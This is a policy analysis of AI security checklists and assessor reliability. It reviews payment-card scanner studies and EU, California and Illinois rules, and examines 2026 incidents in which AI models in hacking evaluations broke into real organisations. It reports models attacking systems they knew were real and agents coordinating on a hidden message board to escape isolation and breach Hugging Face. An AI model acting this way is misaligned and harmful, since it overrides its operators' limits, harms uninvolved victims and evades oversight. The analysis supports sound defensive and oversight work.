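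An AI standard could keep the 1% limit on successful prompt injections in its main text and list the attacks in an annex that a small expert panel updates every few months. Drafting takes two to four years, so attacks listed in the main text could be out of date before the standard took effect. The panel would probably need paid members, since the volunteers who write the electricity standards already struggle to schedule meetings.

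## How reliable are the assessors?

Clear requirements are of little use if assessors pass organisations that don't meet them. Outsiders find it hard to study how often this happens, because nobody has a full list of the faults an assessor should have found. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019), Rahaman, Wang and Yao got around this by building an online shop with deliberate faults and paying to have it certified.

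### A shop with 35 faults

The payment-card standard, PCI DSS, applies to every business that takes cards. A shop's bank expects a self-assessment questionnaire and a passing scan every quarter, but only the largest merchants always need an on-site audit. So for most online shops, the outside assessor is a program that a commercial scanning company runs over the internet.

The researchers' shop, BuggyCart, had 35 vulnerabilities that they could switch on and off. A scanner can't detect six of these from outside because they involve stored data, such as card numbers kept in plain text. A merchant had to fix 26 of the other 29 to get a certificate under the industry's rules.

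The team used six scanning services, four of them on the card industry's approved list. Each service first scanned the shop with every fault switched on. The researchers then fixed only what that scanner insisted on, ordered another scan and, once the shop had passed, counted the faults that remained:

| Scanner | Price | Approved? | Faults found (of 29) | Faults left after certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
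| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

Price was a poor guide to quality. Scanner 4 runs on Scanner 1's infrastructure, so its customers get the same scan for about a sixth of the price. The paper doesn't name the companies, partly because some of them forbid customers to publish test results. A merchant who wanted a strict scanner would have had trouble finding out which one to buy.

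Some faults remained because the scanners never found them. None of the six detected that the shop accepted login details over an unencrypted connection, or found either of the two SQL injection flaws in the login pages, although each sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests. Scanner 2 also reported an SQL injection flaw that didn't exist, and the researchers had to change harmless code to get that scanner's certificate.

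Other faults remained because scanners passed the shop despite finding them. All six scanners detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should be an automatic failure under the industry's guidelines, but only Scanners 2 and 5 required a fix. This is harder to excuse than the missed flaws, because failing a shop for a fault already in the report takes no technical skill. Finding SQL injection from outside is difficult, and four general-purpose website scanners found only one of the two flaws between them.

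### Shops that were really trading

Rahaman and colleagues then checked 1,203 live websites that take card payments. They used 17 tests chosen not to disrupt the sites, and found that 86% had at least one fault that should have disqualified them from certification. They assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, because banks require one, but did not confirm this for each site.

The 86% also depends heavily on one test. On 760 sites, the shop loaded scripts from elsewhere without checking whether anyone had altered them. Only Scanner 2 had objected to this in BuggyCart, so most of the industry apparently didn't treat it as a reason to fail a shop. The paper reports that 520 sites had two or more serious faults, so between 43% and 66% of all sites must still have had a serious fault other than the script problem. 14% of sites accepted sensitive information over an unencrypted connection,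 a fault that every scanner had missed in BuggyCart.

Some banks may share the blame with the scanners. Rahaman and colleagues suggest that these banks might not read the reports carefully, or might let shops trade without sending adequate ones.

In response, the card industry's council passed the paper to the companies that run its test sites, which scanners must get through to be approved. It also said it routinely warns or removes scanners after feedback from their customers. But those customers are merchants, who are more likely to complain about a scanner that fails them than about one that passes them too easily.

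### Who pays for the answer

The merchant chooses and pays the scanning company, so a merchant that keeps failing a strict scan can buy a more lenient one elsewhere. Edelman (2006) made the same point about the "trust" seals that websites display to reassure visitors. A certifier that earns a fee for each seal and nothing for a rejection has little reason to be strict.

Another problem, besides payment, is that the businesses that apply for a certificate may not be typical. In Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the sites that sought and obtained seals were less trustworthy than the rest. Economists call this adverse selection. A dubious site has more to gain from a seal than an honest, well-known site that can do without one. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* gives the figures for TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier. Among more than 500,000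 popular sites, 5.4% of those with its seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

Even a fairly careful certifier could get this result. Suppose 2.5% of all sites are untrustworthy and that these are four times as likely as honest sites to apply. If the certifier rejects half of the untrustworthy applicants and no honest ones, about 4.9% of the certified sites will be untrustworthy. A visitor would then be safer on average at a site without the seal, even though every rejection was correct.

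TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's figures, as the example shows. A better objection is that TRUSTe certified privacy practices, while Edelman's ratings came from SiteAdvisor, which used robots to check websites for safety. Edelman also disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

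A certificate can also look more effective than it is because of who applies for it, as may have happened with Cyber Essentials. A voluntary certificate for AI models could attract either the most careful developers or those with the worst reputations, so a comparison of certified and uncertified models would need to account for this.

### Certified products and the ROCA flaw

Laboratories that evaluate security products under the Common Criteria scheme have much the same incentive as the scanning companies, because the vendor normally chooses and pays them. Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) reports that security experts called the work a paperwork drill, while vendors found it slow and expensive. "We're just going through the motions," a certification director at the security software company Symantec told the magazine.

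These are opinions, and some came from companies that resented the cost. But the scheme's managers could not easily rebut them, because they lacked data on how many vulnerabilities the laboratories had caught. FCW's *GAO* (2006) reports that the US Government Accountability Office had recommended that the managers start measuring the scheme's effectiveness and collect data on the flaws that testing found.

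*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) examines certification in banking, where most standards descend from a 1970 report for the US Defense Department. Murdoch writes in a summary that certifiers' failure to follow the report's recommendations can explain why flaws in certified banking systems went undetected for so long. On this account, the idea of certification was sound, but later schemes left out important parts of it.

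A certificate can also be useful to its holder even if the evaluation was poor. After a fraud, a bank that bought a certified card reader can say that it followed accepted practice. If the customer bears the loss, the bank has little reason to demand a tougher laboratory.

ROCA, a flaw in how some security chips generated RSA keys, is an example of what an evaluation can miss. The flaw made it possible to work out some private keys, which owners keep secret, from the matching public keys, which anyone may see. According to *IEC 15408*, an anonymous reference page, it affected several products with Common Criteria certificates. Vendors handled the certificates differently. For some products, a maintenance report stated that only keys of 3,072 and 3,584 bits still had a certain level of security. A buyer who had read only the original certificate would not have known to avoid the other lengths.

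### Some audits do carry information

Paid assessors' reports can be informative. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law passed after the Enron scandal, requires listed companies to report on their internal controls over financial reporting. Managers give their own assessment under section 302, and outside auditors give theirs under section 404. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (Westland, 2018) compared these reports with publicly known security breaches from 2005 onwards.

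In Westland's model, an adverse opinion from the outside auditors goes with about 8.5% more breaches, and a report from managers that the controls are effective goes with about 2.9% fewer. Westland calculates that the outside audit is three times as informative as the managers' own report, which suggests that an independent assessor adds information even when the company pays for the audit.

But 8.5% is a small difference. If a company with a clean opinion had a 10% chance of a breach, one with an adverse opinion would have about a 10.9% chance. Auditors were also much better at spotting some risks than others. They had given adverse opinions in all the cases of payment-card fraud, though the whole collection had only 12. But they had called the controls effective in 88% of breaches involving lost or stolen portable devices, and they were poor at identifying weaknesses that led to hacking.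 This is perhaps unsurprising, since their main job was to check the accounts. Companies also keep many breaches quiet, so the true relationship could be stronger or weaker.

The share of adverse opinions fell from 16.9% in 2004 to about 2% by 2009. To explain the drop, Westland suggests that companies may have improved their controls or become better at convincing auditors.

Earlier research he reviews suggests that auditors have a reason to be lenient. Companies that had to correct their past accounts were more likely to face lawsuits and to change management and auditors if they had previously reported weak controls. The research found no sign that managers or auditors who had kept quiet about weak controls were more likely to be penalised.

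### What it takes to assess a frontier model

The scanners in the BuggyCart experiment had an easier job than someone assessing one of the most capable AI models. They looked for known types of flaw, and could check many of them with a single request. A model's assessor needs statisticians, people who can invent new attacks, and specialists who can tell whether an answer about a pathogen would really help anyone. Such people are scarce, so two assessment firms could easily reach different verdicts on the same model.

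Even skilled assessors are limited by the access they are given. An assessor who can only send prompts through an API can't see training logs or unreleased versions, and may miss most of the signs that a model has recognised a test. The assessor may also need a version with the outer filters turned off, to see what the model would do if an attacker got past them.

Embedded evaluators could have much of this access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to the idea, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026).

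An evaluator who works inside the company could examine a model during training instead of a few weeks before release. The company would also find it harder to prepare, because there would be no single inspection date. The evaluator could check what staff say about a model against the logs, and see which test results the company chose not to publish.

Being inside the developer's company doesn't make an evaluator independent. If the developer selects the evaluators, pays them and can end the arrangement, they have the same reason to be lenient as a scanning company. They may also come to see problems as their colleagues do. A stronger arrangement would have an outside body choose the evaluators from a pool that all the developers fund. The evaluators would serve fixed terms and have the right to publish their findings after removing dangerous details. They would also need a way to get a release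 delayed, or they might only document a danger that the developer had already decided to accept.

Whoever appoints the evaluators could test them as Rahaman and colleagues tested the scanners. A developer could train copies of a model with known faults, such as a phrase that makes it help with any request, and see which evaluators find them. The faults would have to change regularly so that evaluators couldn't prepare for them. The card industry's council told the researchers that stopping scanners from gaming the council's tests was a priority. More faults would make the test more reliable, since an evaluator who found all of ten planted faults could still miss about a quarter of similar ones.

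### Language models as assessors

Good human assessors are expensive, so companies are already trying language models as assessors. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, none newer than 2025, on judging compliance with the EU AI Act. The models read 120 excerpts from the technical documents of fictional high-risk AI systems and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that each system complied. Three legal experts also rated each excerpt, and the researchers used the median of their ratings as the reference.

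The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, in which 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and large differences count more than small ones. The scores ranged from 0.624 for o3 mini to 0.863 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose ratings were within one point of the experts' middle rating on all but seven excerpts. o3 mini was also lenient, rating 54% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and only 2% lower. When the researchers told GPT-4o, another lenient model, to be harsh and critical, its bias shrank but its ratings matched the experts' less well overall.

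The experts were not very consistent with one another. Their agreement was 0.651 on a related scale, and they rated one excerpt about credit scoring 1, 5 and 5. The models' scores can't be compared directly with the 0.651, partly because the median of three ratings is steadier than any single rating. But a company that hired one of these experts would have got an answer that depended partly on which one it chose.

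The test was also easier than real work in one respect. A language model wrote the excerpts from instructions on whether and how each system should break the rules, so the text often contained evidence of any violation. A real developer that wanted to hide a violation would leave that evidence out.

*ReCon* (Negi, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested eight small models that can run on an ordinary computer, using real security policies from three organisations. Certified auditors provided the policies and their own verdicts on 93 controls from the standard ISO 27002. The best model, Granite 4.1 8B, agreed with the auditors 80.65% of the time.

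That is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered "conformity" would have scored 61%. The model's kappa, this time unweighted, was 0.528. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of conforming controls it recognised and the share of gaps it caught, was 75%. These results would fit a model that recognised about 93% of the conforming controls but caught only about 57% of the gaps. At those rates, its verdicts on the most evenly divided of the three sets of policies would look roughly like this:

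| | Auditor found conformity | Auditor found a gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model passes the control | 51 | 16 | 67 |
| Model fails the control | 4 | 22 | 26 |
| Total | 55 | 38 | 93 |

A busy auditor would naturally reread the 26 failures and trust the passes, but the 16 missed gaps would be among the passes. The models' confidence scores would not help much, because they mostly reflected the verdict. Some of the weaker models also treated the text of the requirement as part of the policy, and so reported evidence that wasn't there. Larger models would probably do better. But even a perfect score would show only that the policy mentioned each control, not that anyone followed it.

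The tools available to the public are more basic. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of them in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, and most are online questionnaires that don't use AI. Ten cover prohibited uses and how to classify high-risk systems, but only four or five cover each of the main duties for high-risk systems, such as data governance, human oversight and cybersecurity. The European Commission's own checker covers none of those duties, although it is mainly meant to tell users which category they are in.

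Tao and colleagues did not see any tool check whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. One chatbot classified a system as prohibited when using GPT-4o but correctly classified the same system as high-risk when using GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot corrected the same kind of mistake only after the user objected, and it might also have changed a correct answer if the user had objected to one. The researchers did not calculate an overall error rate, because the right legal answer often depends on details that their test cases left open. They recommend using the tools for a first look, not as evidence of compliance.

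Automated assessors also make assessments easier to game. A company can privately run its documents through a language model and reword them until they pass, which is harder to do with a human auditor. An assessor that uses a language model should therefore give more weight to evidence that rewording can't change, such as access logs, firewall tests and the results of attacks on the system.

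## Would a checklist have prevented the AI incidents of 2026?

During 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into the computer systems of unrelated organisations. In most of the cases below, someone was testing how well a model could hack. The model was supposed to attack practice targets on a closed network, but it reached real ones. A simple network test would probably have caught the fault in most of these cases. Preventing OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face, the site for sharing models, would have required several different checks.

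All of these judgements benefit from hindsight, and a checklist item is easy to write once somebody has found the fault.

### Closed networks that were open

A common test of hacking ability is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into another machine and find hidden text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude models broke into three real organisations during such exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment.

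The three models responded differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address happened to match the name of the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on. Mythos 5 published malicious code that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the company was real. Mythos 5 probably behaved worse because it was sure it was being tested, although a model that only suspects a test may behave better than usual.

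An assessor could have found the open connection in minutes by trying to reach an outside server from the test machine, as in the specimen checklist's firewall item. Finding the fault from the models' behaviour would have taken far longer. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found break-ins in six. Someone choosing transcripts at random would have to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the six.

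A procedural item that asked only whether Irregular had reviewed the fictional name would have been less useful, because an assessor would have marked "yes". According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company normally checks that a fictional name doesn't belong to a real business, but its initial review missed this one because the web address was little known. New web addresses also appear all the time, so Irregular now wants to repeat the check before each run.

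Banning internet access from every test wouldn't make sense either. Irregular argues that realistic tests sometimes need it, since real attackers use the internet. A better checklist item would require a model's actual access to match both the written agreement and the model's instructions. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed offline if the instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Clear scope instructions would be worth requiring too, but as a second safeguard, because Opus 4.7 kept going after it recognised a real target.

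The same environment caused problems for other developers. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another organisation. Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had reported, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that OpenAI also disclosed a case.

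In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had reached systems at three companies in May. Accounts differ on how far it got. According to Google's statement, quoted in Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), the model gained access and stopped once it determined that the systems were real. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that the model stopped before completing the action. Google thought it did not need to disclose the incidents, because the model had stopped.

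Irregular traces the cases disclosed after Anthropic's to a single scenario. Its account mentions only one matching web address and one similar one, so it is unclear how Google's third company fits in. Either way, one good check of Irregular's environment could have protected four customers, and any of them could have asked for it. The SC Media commentary proposes that every test leave a record of its exact configuration, so that a customer could find out months later whether a newly discovered fault had affected its runs. An assessor could easily check for such a record.

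### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI's case was harder to prevent. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) traces it to May, when agents that should have worked alone began leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both in late May. After an outage in early July, security staff rebuilt the affected service and the company restarted its tests, but the people leading the response did not understand the significance of the agents' message board. The agents were online again by 8 July, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, looking for answers to a hacking test. OpenAI's security monitoring did not alert staff to the activity until 19 July.

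This set-up might well have passed the sample firewall item. OpenAI had cut the test machines off from the internet but let them use an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service was connected to the internet. The agents got through it using flaws that nobody knew about, so a scan for known flaws would not have found them. But a stricter settings check could have required that no service available to the tests be connected to the internet. OpenAI would have failed that check, but could have met the requirement by supplying the packages from a copy downloaded beforehand.

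The lack of monitoring was also easy to find. OpenAI had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The version it had at the time might have done worse, because OpenAI improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour during the investigation. Someone would also have had to act on the alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings, much as Target's staff had in 2013. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An assessor could use an unannounced drill to test whether they follow it.

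Some of the tasks gave the agents a reason to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may have had no solution. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A checklist could require testers to identify tasks that no model has solved and give the agents a safe way to stop.

Testing the model's behaviour during training might have given a warning. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. But the results would have depended heavily on the set-up. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A reassuring result for the product would therefore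 have been weak evidence of how the agents inside the company would behave.

Testing one agent at a time could also have missed the problem. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (August 2026). OpenAI describes one exchange in which an agent held back from an unauthorised action until another agent told it to go ahead. A realistic behavioural test would need many agents and a secure environment to run them in, so the network checks have to come first.

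### A verdict on each incident

There is much less information about the Australian case. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, lists Services Australia's Medicare portal among the outside systems that agents reached. It says OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach but does not say which safeguard failed. An organisation that deletes its logs after 90 days, which the article calls typical, would have had six days left to examine those from the breach. A deadline for notifying victims would help them examine their logs in time, but it would not prevent the breach.

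| Incident | Safeguard that failed | Judgement in hindsight | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | Isolation, monitoring and escalation | A settings check would have caught some of the faults; a behavioural test might have given a warning | The missing monitors and the internal service's connection were visible, but the software flaws were unknown. Misbehaviour had increased during training. |
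| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Network isolation | A settings check would have caught it; a behavioural test might have shown the added danger | A trial connection would have succeeded when it should have failed. The model also continued after recognising a real target. |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Network isolation | Same as for Opus 4.7 | A behavioural test might have shown how readily the model took real systems for simulated ones. |
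| Anthropic, research model | Network isolation | A settings check would have caught it | The model stopped once it recognised a real target, so it might have passed a behavioural test. |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Network isolation | A settings check would have caught it | Irregular describes the same fault in the environment. |
| Google, Gemini | Network isolation | A settings check would have caught it | Google says the model stopped by itself, so a behavioural test might have raised no concern. |
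| Medicare portal | Not stated | Neither, on this evidence | The right check depends on what failed. |

A checklist that covered only released products would have missed the faults in these test environments, where developers often switch off a model's outer safeguards. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta in a letter how it decides to approve reduced safeguards. A checklist could require a named person to approve each reduction after confirming that the test environment is secure.

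### The ten practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. In the National Law Review's summary, a "control incident" is a significant action that nobody instructed an agent to take and that compromises the operator's explicit or implicit limits on the task or the operator's means of human oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of this but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

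The break-ins in Irregular's environment probably count as control incidents. Anthropic had told its models to attack a target and had not limited where they could look, but attacking an uninvolved company clearly broke an implicit limit. Prompt injection does not count, because the agencies treat an attacker's hidden instruction as an instruction. This helps investigators separate an agent's own departures from outside attacks. But a company could then truthfully report no control incidents while its agents obeyed attackers every day, so a checklist would need to count successful injections separately.

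The agencies advise developers to assume, when designing controls, that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so one working firewall isn't enough. An assessor could switch off the first barrier in a copy of the test environment and check that a second still blocks the connection.

The practices fall into five phases: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Most of them could supply at least one yes/no item. The items below are illustrations, not the agencies' wording:

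| Phase and practice | Possible yes/no item | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare: 1. Technical controls | A trial connection to an unapproved address fails | How much access the task needs |
| Prepare: 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | A senior leader approved the risk assessment before the run | Whether the risk was acceptable |
| Detect: 3. Monitoring | Opening a "canary", a decoy that no agent should reach, sets off an alert | Whether the decoys are in the right places |
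| Detect: 4. Protecting the monitors | The agent's account cannot change the logs | How well the monitors catch new behaviour |
| Respond: 5. Evidence | Staff can reconstruct a run that the assessor picks | Whether they have understood its cause |
| Respond: 6. Shutdown | In a drill, the agents stop within a set time | Which activity is serious enough to stop |
| Recover: 7. Checks before restart | Records show that the monitors, network limits and shutdown worked before the restart | Whether the new controls would stop a different attack |
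| Report: 8. Affected parties | Victims receive notice within a set number of days | How much detail to share |
| Report: 9. Government | The company filed every legally required report on time | Which near-misses to report voluntarily |
| Report: 10. The public | None as written | When and what to publish |

The tenth practice is the hardest to test. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes it as sharing details with the public where appropriate and as early as feasible, and Stevens and colleagues wanted standards to replace this kind of wording.

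The seventh practice fits the Hugging Face case best, because OpenAI restarted its tests after an incident it had not fully understood. The agencies suggest replaying the incident to confirm that the new controls would have caught it. This might not have been enough in July, since the agents found new ways out after the restart. An assessor should replay the recorded actions instead of running the agents again. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a NIST workshop warned that incidents are hard to reproduce because an AI system's output can vary under similar conditions.

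NIST published its report on that workshop in November. Participants had also warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use many connected services. The TechRadar piece similarly criticizes the practices for naming four layers to monitor (the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network) but leaving out the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. Its author works for a security vendor, but the criticism is correct, and an assessor could check whether revoking an agent's credentials ends its access. NIST now plans to update its main guide to incident response, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that a possible second part would cover misuse and malfunction.

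The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 reports of unauthorised actions that the four developers disclosed between July and October, and puts the likely total above 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. In one, an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to police in Philadelphia, and nobody detected it for 72 days. The rising number of known cases doesn't show that agents are getting worse, since Anthropic found its three break-ins only because it went back and looked.

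### A release that OpenAI withheld

A failed check stopped one release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). A settings check could not have found this fault, because it was in the model's behaviour. Shelving the model had an obvious commercial cost, so it is better evidence than a test that a company had no reason to fail.

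However, OpenAI ran the tests and made the decision itself. An outside checklist would need to set the pass condition before anyone saw the results, and an independent assessor would need access to those results. Otherwise a company could cancel a release after one bad result and explain away the next one.

Withholding a release also doesn't make a model safe to run inside the company. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a check before release would have come too late. The same behavioural test would be more useful before a developer gives a model tools and leaves it running, and the limit on failures would depend on how secure the environment is. By December, Gray Swan was testing a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. A customer considering it would want to know whether it had passed the test that GPT-6.1 failed, and whether OpenAI had changed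 the pass condition.

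## Who could require compliance, and what follows from failure?

OpenAI chose to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and no outside body could have forced it to. A checklist has force only if somebody can penalise a company that fails it or refuse to buy, insure or allow its product. In ordinary computer security, that force has come from government purchasing, private contracts, insurers, courts and legislation. AI developers face early versions of most of these pressures, but hardly any of the pressures are tied to a test that a model could fail.

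### Buyers, card networks and insurers

A government can set terms for its own suppliers without passing a law. Since 2014, the UK has required Cyber Essentials for many central government contracts that involve personal or sensitive information. In the US, a cloud company generally needs FedRAMP authorisation before federal agencies will use its service. A company that fails loses those sales but can still sell to other customers.

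The US government has also used purchasing to influence language models. Executive Order 14319, signed in July 2025, required agencies to buy only models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". If a vendor breaks the resulting contract terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. A security checklist could replace the two principles in such a contract. FedRAMP is not a substitute for that checklist, because it covers the cloud service that hosts a model and sets no limit on how often the model follows hidden instructions.

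Card networks can reach far more companies than a single buyer. They put PCI DSS into their contracts with banks, and the banks put it into their contracts with merchants. A merchant that breaks the rules may have to pay charges passed on by its bank, or lose the ability to take cards, which would close most online shops. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the large cloud marketplaces where many businesses get their models. A marketplace could easily refuse any model without a valid signature. It might be slower to remove a popular model for failing a prompt-injection test, because it earns money when customers use it.

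An insurer can charge more for weak controls, refuse cover, or dispute a claim. In *Travelers v. International Control Services* (2022), an insurer asked a US court to cancel a policy after a ransomware attack, arguing that the customer had wrongly stated on its application that it used multi-factor authentication. The two sides soon agreed to cancel the policy, which left the customer without cover.

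Insurers don't yet have claims data on AI like Marsh's data on hardening, so they can't be sure which requirements or limits to set. Some may prefer to avoid the risk, and Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, instead links insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. An insurer that relies on a lax audit has to pay the resulting claims, whereas a scanning company that passes a shop that should have failed usually pays nothing.

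### What counts as reasonable care

If a court has to decide after an incident whether a company took reasonable care, it can compare the company's practices with a published checklist. California's attorney general wrote in the *California Data Breach Report* (2016) that failing to implement all the CIS Controls relevant to an organisation "constitutes a lack of reasonable security". Ohio instead rewards compliance through a 2018 law, which gives companies a defence against certain data breach lawsuits if they reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as the CIS Controls or SP 800-53.

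California considered a similar reward for AI developers, but the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that it was weakened and then removed. One early version gave a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage if an approved private organisation had certified the model. The next version offered only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove.

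The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit against a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). This seems sensible while nobody knows how reliable AI assessors are, since a developer could otherwise buy legal protection from a lenient assessor. But it gives developers less reason to pay for an audit, and SB 813 doesn't require them to get one.

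### Europe's presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act has a more formal way of giving a voluntary standard legal weight. The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as an appropriate level of cybersecurity, and harmonised standards supply the detail:

1. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard.
2. A committee of experts drafts it, and the national standards bodies comment and vote.
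3. The Commission checks the result and lists it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. Under Article 40 of the Act, a system that follows the listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements that the standard covers.

An authority can act against a system that follows the standard only if it shows that the system still breaks the law. A developer may ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, but this will often cost more.

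The standards are late. The Commission wanted them by April 2025, but the first draft, prEN 18286 on quality management, entered public consultation only that October. Probably none has reached the Official Journal yet, in which case no developer can use the presumption of conformity. Like ISO/IEC 42001, prEN 18286 is about how a company organises its work, so it wouldn't give an assessor a limit on how many prompt injections may succeed. A planned cybersecurity standard may come closer to setting one.

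The missing standards were one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the high-risk duties. The duties now begin in December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

General-purpose models, including large language models, come under separate rules that the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model through an API or its source code. It can also ask the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

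These powers are considerable, but the Commission has no harmonised standard to apply here either. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Under the code, each developer of the most capable models is expected to define and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Commission can challenge those criteria, but the code contains no number like the 1% in the specimen checklist.

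### What Illinois will audit

Illinois is the third US state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first of the three to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin in 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the audit to developers with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks, defined as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets risk thresholds, secures unreleased weights and manages risks from using its models internally.

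The auditor checks whether the developer has met these requirements, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

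The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which cover how to gather and report evidence but do not specify which attacks a model should withstand. The framework must describe how the developer approaches incorporating national and international standards, but the developer chooses which ones.

An auditor who checks each developer against its own framework could report more harshly on the one with the safer model. Suppose one developer promises that its model will help with no more than 0.1% of requests about chemical weapons, and another promises only to test for such help and consider the findings. If the first measures a rate of 0.2%, it has broken its framework. The second could measure 5% and still comply, as long as it considered the result.

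The Act's reporting rule is also narrow. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody has reported any injuries from the intrusion into Hugging Face, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws form a de facto national compliance standard, because developers will offer their best models in those states as well as everywhere else. The laws may well standardize paperwork nationwide, but requiring developers to publish a framework does not establish a common technical test.

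### California's verifiers and auditors

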